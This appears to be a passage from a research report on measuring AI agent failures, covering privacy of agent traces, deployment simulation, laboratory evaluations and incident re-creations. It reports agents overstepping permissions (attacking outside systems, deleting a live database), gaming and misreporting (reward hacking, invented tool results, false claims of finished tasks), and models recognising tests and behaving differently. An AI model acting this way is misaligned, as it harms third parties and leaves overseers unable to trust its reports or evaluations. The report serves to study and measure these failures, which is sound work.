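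Crashes are easier to detect than agent failures, however, because they leave damage and often involve another driver who may call the police. An agent can send a file to the wrong place without anyone noticing, so inspectors would need to check a sample of traces from companies that reported nothing.

NHTSA's order covers a short list of manufacturers and operators, whereas almost any business can run an agent. A similar rule for agents could start with the developers and vendors whose servers handle many customers' sessions, because they hold the exposure counts and some of the evidence of failures. The rule would not cover agents that deployers run on their own computers with downloaded models.

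## Privacy and commercial secrecy

An inspector who read a sample of a company's traces would probably see confidential information as well as the agent's mistakes, because a trace records whatever the agent reads, and an agent can't do much office work without reading some.

### What a trace can hold

Suppose the shoe shop's agent does four jobs in one week:

| Job | What the trace then holds | Who could suffer from a leak |
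|---|---|---|
| Refund a double charge | The customer's name, address and purchases | The customer |
| Repair the checkout page | Source code and the password to the payment system | The shop and everyone who pays it |
| Summarise a lawyer's letter about a faulty batch of shoes | Confidential legal advice | The shop, if a customer sues |
| Draft a warning to an employee who keeps arriving late | The employee's conduct | The employee |

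Even a careful researcher's copy of the trace is a security risk for as long as the password in it works. The lawyer's letter could lose its legal privilege if the shop shows it to outsiders.

Larger companies hold more confidential material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions financial records, health data, business plans and unpublished research. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, regulated firms say that strict rules govern who may see legal material or drug-safety reports.

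Traces also expose the employees who use the agent. They show what each person asked for, at what time, and how much help that person needed.

### Why removing names is not enough

Software can delete names, email addresses and card numbers before anyone reads a trace, but the remaining details may still point to one person. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees. One in 20 works in the legal department, one in 10 works in the Leeds office, and one in 50 was working late on a particular Sunday. If these facts are unrelated, the number of employees who fit all three is about

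10,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1.

A colleague would probably know who it was.

AI models are good at picking up such clues. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from signs such as file names, vocabulary and project documents. An occupation doesn't identify anyone by itself, but it could be one of the three facts in the calculation.

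A trace can reveal an unannounced product even with people's names removed. Deleting business details too would protect the company, but it would destroy much of the evidence. A reviewer needs account numbers to tell whether the agent refunded the right customer, and needs the code to tell whether the agent changed more than the programmer asked.

### What the developers' terms allow

OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic does not do so without explicit permission. These terms restrict training but don't by themselves stop a developer from counting failures. Anthropic's study of tool calls by customers' agents shows that some aggregate research is possible.

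In practice, developers have left business customers out of some of their most detailed studies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI's main method for forecasting misbehaviour, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Their main experiments excluded three kinds of traffic:

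- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which companies build OpenAI's models into their own software
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

Most company agents would fall into one of these groups. A separate experiment did cover coding agents, but its traces came from OpenAI's own employees. So the main forecasts could be accurate for ChatGPT but badly wrong for a bank's payment agent.

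Zero data retention makes even more data unavailable, because the developer deletes a customer's prompts and the model's responses after processing each request. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers, but in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping data for at least 30 days when customers use its strongest models. Anthropic argued that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless alone. It expected the change to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

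For many companies, an AI developer that stores their data counts as another data vendor, so they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built systems that monitor traffic while the customer controls the stored data. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* dates the start of OpenAI's rollout to 22 September. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version reached public beta in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives its current retention rules.

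| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | For eligible API customers | For eligible customers; only a temporary option on its strongest generally available models |
| New monitoring system | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Where the data stays | Customer-controlled storage; OpenAI is also developing storage of its own that only the customer can unlock | The customer's own cloud account |
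| What happens after an alert | The customer can investigate; OpenAI staff see only the alert's category and severity | The customer's staff investigate; Anthropic staff cannot read the conversations |

Anthropic's system can flag deliberate misuse as well as overreach, such as an agent exploiting a software flaw to enter a database its user never mentioned. These alerts give deployers evidence they may not have had before. But Anthropic can't check the alerts against the conversations, so it can't measure the system's precision unless customers report which alerts were real.

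Short retention periods also prevent later searches. If Anthropic had deleted its internal transcripts after 30 days, it could not have searched them seven months later and found its fourth cybersecurity incident.

### How Clio turns conversations into counts

A developer that does hold conversations can study them without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in stages:

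1. An AI model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as "What task is the user working on?" Its instructions tell it to omit private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
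4. A second model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group.

The conversation about the shoe shop's refund might be grouped with others under "Resolve duplicate payments". The analyst would not see the customer's name or the shop's.

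Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it identified the broad topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups.

The protection depends on AI models following instructions, so it has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and showed that layered protections of this kind can leak private details. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London examined one set of results for Anthropic and identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues dispute that this audit is conclusive.

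Anthropic's study of coding expertise shows how much this kind of analysis can reveal. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to read each session and classify the kind of work, the user's expertise and whether the user got what they wanted. Sessions were at least partly successful 77% of the time for users rated as novices, compared with 91–92% for those rated intermediate or better.

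Those failure rates have a proper denominator, which is rare in this field. But they measure failed tasks, so they miss cases where an agent completes a task by breaking a rule. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. It checked some of the model's labels against telemetry, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. Telemetry can't similarly confirm that an agent exceeded its authority.

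### What the aggregates leave out

Minimum group sizes protect privacy, but they also hide rare failures. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts. The Replit database deletion involved one account, so it would either disappear or end up inside a broader group such as "Manage application databases". The 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage that Tang and colleagues found would disappear too. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to improve privacy, which will hide more rare failures.

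Summaries also lose context. For example, a summary may record that an agent issued a refund but omit that the shop required a manager's approval. For each question, the system puts a conversation into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

The groups are a poor basis for a failure rate in any case. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, even when the assistant behaved well. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, and a second run on the same data produces different groups. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories, including "nothing notable", and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

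Fixed categories still need checking, which normally requires people to read some conversations. METR partly avoided this when it used the system to study how much time coding agents save. It compared Claude's estimates of task times with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. A similar test for overreach would need a public set of traces in which people had already identified the overreach, and the results might not apply to private traces.

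### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one record. It usually works by adding random noise. Take two sets of data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one incident. A method *M* has differential privacy at level ε if, for any set of possible results *S*,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S),

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. When ε is small, the published result is almost equally likely whether or not the incident happened, so nobody can learn much about that incident from it.

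Suppose 100 companies each count their agent incidents, and the average is 3. Before reporting, each company adds a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1. One incident changes the count by 1, so this gives ε = 1, which means any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the incident as without it.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. For one company, that is a large error. The noise exceeds 1 in either direction about 37% of the time, so a report of 4 could easily come from a company with 3 incidents or 5. Across 100 companies, the errors partly cancel, and the total of 300 has a standard error of

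√100 × 1.4 ≈ 14,

or about 5%. Researchers would learn the total fairly accurately while each company's count stayed blurred.

This setting hides any single incident but doesn't hide a company's whole history. A company with 40 incidents would still report a number close to 40, which is easy to distinguish from zero. Hiding all 40 at the same level of protection requires noise with a scale of 40.

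| Incidents the noise can hide | Standard error if each company adds its own noise | Standard error if noise is added once, to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 141 | 14 |
| 40 | 566 | 57 |

Adding noise to each count separately to protect 40 incidents makes the total of 300 incidents useless. Adding noise once, to the total, leaves a tolerable error of about 19%, but someone has to calculate the true total first.

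Rare failures remain difficult to count. If only three of the 100 companies had lost a live database, an error of 14 would be much larger than the count itself. Repeated reports also weaken the privacy protection. If a company reported the same count 12 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the reports and reduce the error from 1.4 to 0.4.

Researchers have also applied differential privacy to conversations. *Urania* (2025) describes a system similar to Clio whose privacy guarantee does not depend on an AI model to leave out private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026) used this approach to study how people generate and edit images with AI. The guarantee covers each conversation individually, so it might not protect a secret product that a company's agent worked on in 10,000 sessions.

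### Pooling losses under encryption

Companies can calculate a joint total without showing anyone their own figures. An MIT-led team built a platform for this called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, companies had often refused to send data on their cyber losses to a trusted third party because criminals could break into it or its staff could accidentally leak the data.

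With SCRAM, each company encrypts its data before sending it. The platform adds up the figures while they are still encrypted, and every participant has to help decrypt the result. Even the researchers never see an individual company's losses.

The first calculation covered six large firms, 49 security incidents and 171 recommended security measures, according to Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020), which elsewhere mentions seven companies. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* reported that the team identified three kinds of security failure that had each cost the firms more than $1 million in total, including failure to prevent malware attacks.

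This shows that rival firms will pool figures they would otherwise keep secret, which matters more here than the results. Six firms are too few to show which of the 171 measures work. If each firm either has a measure or lacks it, there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns across the six, so some measures must share a pattern, and the data can't separate their effects.

Encryption also can't correct a false or incomplete figure. It protects the figures that firms submit, but the published result can still reveal them, a limit that *Advancing SCRAM*, by Magrefty and Lo, sets out to address. Suppose six firms publish a total loss of $10 million. If five of them share their figures and find that they lost $7 million between them, they know that the sixth lost $3 million.

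Differential privacy would help with that last problem. The platform could add noise once, to the encrypted total, so the errors would be the smaller ones in the table and no one would see the true figure. For agent incidents, the companies would first have to agree on what to count.

### Data protection and monitoring at work

British and EU data protection law applies when a trace contains information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for using that information, and must not collect more than it needs or keep it longer than necessary. Often the developer handles the data on the company's behalf, in which case it can act only on the company's instructions and can't decide by itself to pass traces to a university. The law makes allowances for research with suitable safeguards, and it doesn't apply to truly anonymous data.

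Employees have further protection. UK employers generally have to tell workers about monitoring and keep it proportionate. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can track staff's behaviour or performance. A company that keeps traces to find agent failures would therefore need a separate justification for using them to rate its staff, even though a model can easily produce such ratings.

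### Access for independent researchers

Developers and deployers have a stake in how their failure rates look, so outsiders have good reason to want the underlying data. Researchers may also ask questions that a company would not. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI developers often answer the developers' own questions.

That report describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies. Each team received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their write-ups only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that would help people break its rules.

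The outside researchers had limited independence because Anthropic chose the partners, ran the analysis, checked every group and decided what to release. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. The researchers could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused the model to answer incorrectly.

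The pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Extending it to these customers would raise several objections, and the methods above address some better than others.

| Objection | What would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders would read customers' data | Clio or Urania | Small groups or repeated details may still reveal something |
| Rivals would learn about the company's losses | Encrypted pooling, with noise added to the total | Small pools give imprecise answers |
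| Usage figures would reveal who a developer's customers are | Publishing only industry totals | Nobody can compare individual developers |
| The work would take too much staff time | Automated analysis | Legal and privacy reviews are still slow |
| A lawsuit or regulator could use the findings | None of these methods | The company needs legal protection |

Privacy objections therefore justify restricting access, but not refusing it altogether. National statistics offices already let approved researchers work with confidential business records in secure settings, and staff check the results before releasing them. A deployer could similarly let a researcher read a few hundred traces on its own systems and take away only the classifier's precision and recall. The researcher would still see confidential material, so the deployer would have to exclude some traces, such as those containing legal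 advice, and disclose how many it excluded.

Fear of liability is harder to overcome. Even if the traces are encrypted and a failure rate reveals nothing about any customer, that rate can still be evidence against the company.

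## How deployment records compare with laboratory evaluations

Laboratory evaluations avoid most of these obstacles. A tester gives an agent an invented task in an artificial environment, so there is no customer data to protect and normally no customer who could sue. The tester can also run the same task hundreds of times and calculate how often the agent fails.

An evaluation estimates how likely an agent is to fail in situations the tester chose, often because they are difficult or hostile. Good deployment records would show how often agents fail in ordinary use, where such situations may be rare.

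### From a test result to a rate in use

Suppose a tester builds a task that the shoe shop's agent can finish only by getting around the rule that a manager must approve large refunds. The agent breaks the rule in 30% of runs. In real use, this situation arises once in 100,000 sessions. The resulting failure rate is

0.30 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 3 per million sessions.

A company that runs 10,000 sessions a year would see one such failure about every 33 years. A developer whose customers run a billion sessions a year would see 3,000 a year. To get the overall failure rate, one would repeat this multiplication for every situation that can arise and add the results.

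A company that finds 3 failures per million sessions in its logs can't infer the 30% failure rate from that figure, because its agent might handle a common situation almost perfectly or a rare one badly. The difference matters when the agent's work changes. If a new approval rule made the rare situation 100 times more common, the same agent would fail in 300 sessions per million.

A model might fail 30% of the time in a situation that arises in 1 in 100,000 conversations. Testers usually know the failure rate but have to guess how often the situation arises. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this guess by testing an unreleased model on a random sample of real conversations.

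### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have an AI grader label the known kinds.
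5. Use the share of responses with each label as the forecast for that behaviour.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Common situations appear often in the sample and rare ones seldom do, so nobody has to estimate how common each one is.

The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

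The forecasts for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, are the best test of the method because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. However, the researchers improved the simulation and revised these forecasts after the model's release, so they were not strictly pre-release predictions. The results for the earlier models are retrospective.

The forecast and the measured rate both depend on the same graders. If the graders miss half of all cases, both numbers halve and the forecast still looks accurate. The study therefore shows how well the simulation predicts the measured rate, but the true rate could be higher.

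### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Both these prompts and the simulation could be used to forecast the rates of nine categories of disallowed content. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

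The difficult prompts wrongly suggested, for example, that GPT-5.1 was more likely than GPT-5 to help with violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses to 4.1% of them, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 to 19.7 for GPT-5.1. The 4.1% was also about 200 times GPT-5.1's rate in real use, as one would expect from prompts chosen because they cause trouble.

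Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from the previous model.

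In the main planned test, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they were stable. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

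Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the method is. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| States something as true that its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
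| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which an assumption of no change would have missed. It did worse on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

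Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. When they used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the results should have matched the model's real rates, but often didn't. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference in how the simulation generated responses.

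Typical errors were much smaller than 21-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000, the true rate would typically be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough for planning, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

The method can also find misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search later found it in a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

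### Replaying agents that use tools

Most of these conversations were ordinary chats. An agent's session is harder to replay because each step depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent under test tries to run a command, this model invents a plausible result. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave it four things:

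- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run some commands for real
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used its coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what random guessing would produce.

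The simulated sessions also produced roughly the same rates of misbehaviour as the real ones when both used GPT-5.4. This shows that the artificial tools were realistic for a model already in use. It is weaker evidence that they would be realistic for a new model, because a new model may try commands that nobody has tried before, and the original session is less help in inventing the results of those commands. The team then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

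Coding is probably one of the easier cases for laboratory evaluation, because a copy of the code recreates much of the original environment. To evaluate a bank's payment agent, someone would have to simulate the bank's systems equally well.

### Forecasts from public chats

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Predictions from replaying 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

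That is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old, but the average obscures much worse results in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out as closest to agents' work. The errors for these categories, which include false claims about tools and about finished tasks, were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the chats in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles agents' work.

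Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the main study's average error for the honesty-related categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Public data are therefore a reasonable way for outsiders to check a chatbot, but a poor way to check an agent.

### When a model recognises a test

An evaluation can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness by showing GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also checked how often the model had reasoned, while doing the original task, about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

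| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 labels it a test | Model reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

Conventional evaluations were easy to spot, often from signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations labelled as tests came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork. The second column has lower figures because a model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. But in tests for misalignment, the model reasoned about oversight in at least 62% of cases.

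GPT-5.2 is now about a year old, and newer models are better at detecting tests. OpenAI has found that they can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and that inconsistent tool results or data can reveal a test. A replay that fooled GPT-5.2 might therefore not fool a model released today. Monitoring after release may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

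The usual worry is that a model will behave well in tests and badly in real use, so that dangerous behaviour goes undetected before release, as Bengio and colleagues warn. But a model may also behave worse in a test if it thinks nothing around it is real and no one can be harmed. Anthropic ran into this second problem when it tried to reproduce its own incidents. Tests can therefore understate or overstate dangerous behaviour, and the direction of the error may differ from one test to another.

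### Re-creating the 2026 incidents

After Claude models attacked real systems during misconfigured security exercises, Anthropic built a simulated version in which a model could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope and attacking outsiders. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system.

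Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time. The improvement over Mythos 5 is too large to be chance, but the difference between the two successors is not meaningful.

Anthropic is cautious about what these figures say about real use, for several reasons:

- An AI "auditor" ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates.
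- Anthropic doesn't know how often an impossible task or unclear permission arises in real use.
- In every run where a model did severe harm, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was right.

The last point is the hardest to deal with, because a simulated test can't easily separate a reckless model from a perceptive one. Anthropic's main concern about the original Mythos 5 incident was that the model explained away evidence that its targets were real. In a simulation, a model that concludes its targets aren't real is correct. The newer models had lower rates partly because they concluded less often that they were in a simulation. They were also less likely to do harm when they did conclude this.

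Anthropic also tried a version without the security exercise, giving agents ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest rate at 70%, although it did severe harm in only 27% of runs in the security exercise. A company choosing between models could therefore get a different ranking from each test.

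In a third method, which resembles deployment simulation, Anthropic took transcripts of the real incidents, stopped each one just before a harmful step and let other models choose the next action. Opus 5 always declined to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to an attack. It almost never declined at a similar point in the incident involving an unreleased research model. These tests used real events, but the model had to continue from another model's decisions, and most of the tests covered only one turn.

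Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It now includes this scenario in its standard pre-release testing, along with two others based on the summer's incidents, so in this case field evidence directly improved the laboratory's tests.

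### Failures that attack tests leave out

Public incident catalogues can show which failures an evaluation doesn't cover at all. Kumar and colleagues compared their Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a 2024 set of tests for hijacking. InjecAgent combines 17 agent tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool returns text containing an attacker's hidden instruction, and the agent passes if it doesn't comply.

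The registry sorts incidents into 12 "attack surfaces", or kinds of system. The researchers map the 1,054 cases to three of them: office assistants (434 cases), web-browsing agents (434) and coding agents (186). The other nine include agents that operate a whole computer, agents' memory stores, and systems in which several agents work together.

All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures without one, and 87 of those caused realised harm. Some of the 92 involve physical machines such as driverless cars. In 38 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 34 of those caused realised harm. An agent that resists every attack in InjecAgent could still delete a live database during a code freeze, as Replit's agent did.

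InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, so this isn't a fault in it. The problem arises when a company treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Other well-known test sets have a similar gap. AgentDojo's 629 security cases are all attacks, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from their own users.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that occur without an attacker by varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of its systems and its means of recovering from errors. A tester could, for example, give an agent an unnecessary permission to delete live data and see whether the agent uses it. Testers can draw such scenarios from the registry, but they can't use it to decide how many tests each scenario deserves, because the number of published incidents depends on who publishes them.

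### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Some evaluations do cover misbehaviour without an attacker. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring of a task without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

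The test has 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
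| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing a model, and they come from a single tester that ran every model on the same scenarios. No deployment record allows such a comparison. But the percentages don't predict how often a model would cheat at a particular company, because that depends on the company's tasks. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, but its cheating rate at a company could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on how much of the company's work consisted of that one task.

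The closest real-world counterpart is a collection of public complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and an AI classifier labels 6.0% of them as reward hacking. This figure can't be compared with Gray Swan's because it is a share of complaints rather than sessions.

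The collection also seems to overrepresent severe failures. Severe cases, which include irreversible harm, make up 3.4% of its reports, whereas Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in 0.07% of the breakdowns in public coding sessions. The definitions differ, but people are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misread request.

Cheating makes other evaluations less reliable too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model may appear to have solved a difficult problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. A deployer that relies on the score could then give the agent work it can't do.

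*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes work. Anthropic has some evidence for this. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This shows that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour, but not that a released model with a 4% cheating rate is more dangerous at work than one with a 1% rate.

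### Where the two kinds of evidence agree and clash

Laboratory tests and deployment records point to fairly similar causes of agent overreach. In Anthropic's re-creations, models did harm when they couldn't finish a task by permitted means. OpenAI and Anthropic both found agents working around restrictions in ordinary internal use, and overeagerness is the most common label in the collection of public complaints, at 43%. The pattern is unlikely to be only an artefact of artificial tests, because it appears in such different sources.

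Deployment records and laboratory evaluations also agree to some extent about which models behave better. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the responses. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

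The agreement is surprising because most WildChat conversations are mundane, while Petri's are designed to be extreme. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults may be a good guide to dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults. If the second explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

Deployment records and laboratory evaluations appear to conflict most in their failure rates. In Anthropic's monitoring, agents got around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, while its re-creation produced severe harm in up to 82% of runs. Both figures can be right, because the re-creation put the model in a difficult situation every time, and most real work doesn't.

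The failure of Anthropic's audits is a more serious disagreement between laboratory tests and deployment. The pre-release tests suggested that incidents as severe as those that later occurred were unlikely. Knowing how often each tested situation arises in real use would not have helped, because the tests did not include the situation that led to the incidents.

Researchers could check deployment records and laboratory results against each other if they knew how often the test situation arises in real work. Suppose an agent gets around a block in 30% of laboratory runs, and telemetry shows that agents meet such a block in one session in 1,000. The expected rate is then 300 failures per million sessions. If the company's monitor reports only 3 per million, it may be missing 99% of cases, real blocks may be less tempting than the artificial ones, or the agent may have behaved worse in the laboratory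 because it recognised that it was being tested. Reading a few hundred sessions in which an agent met a block would help distinguish these explanations.

### What only a laboratory can test

Deployment records describe models that are already in use, so they come too late to stop a release. Deployment simulation helps with this, but it can find only failures common enough to appear in its sample. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million would have about a 10% chance of containing even one case.

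In a laboratory evaluation, a tester can create a dangerous situation directly and repeat it as often as necessary. Using deployment records to learn how often an agent with access to a power grid switches it off would mean risking real outages, so failures like this are better studied in the laboratory.

Laboratories can also change one thing at a time, which makes causes much easier to identify. Anthropic did this with the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had confused with a fictional target. The researchers restarted the model partway through with different evidence in front of it:

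| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit message that access was prohibited | 0% |

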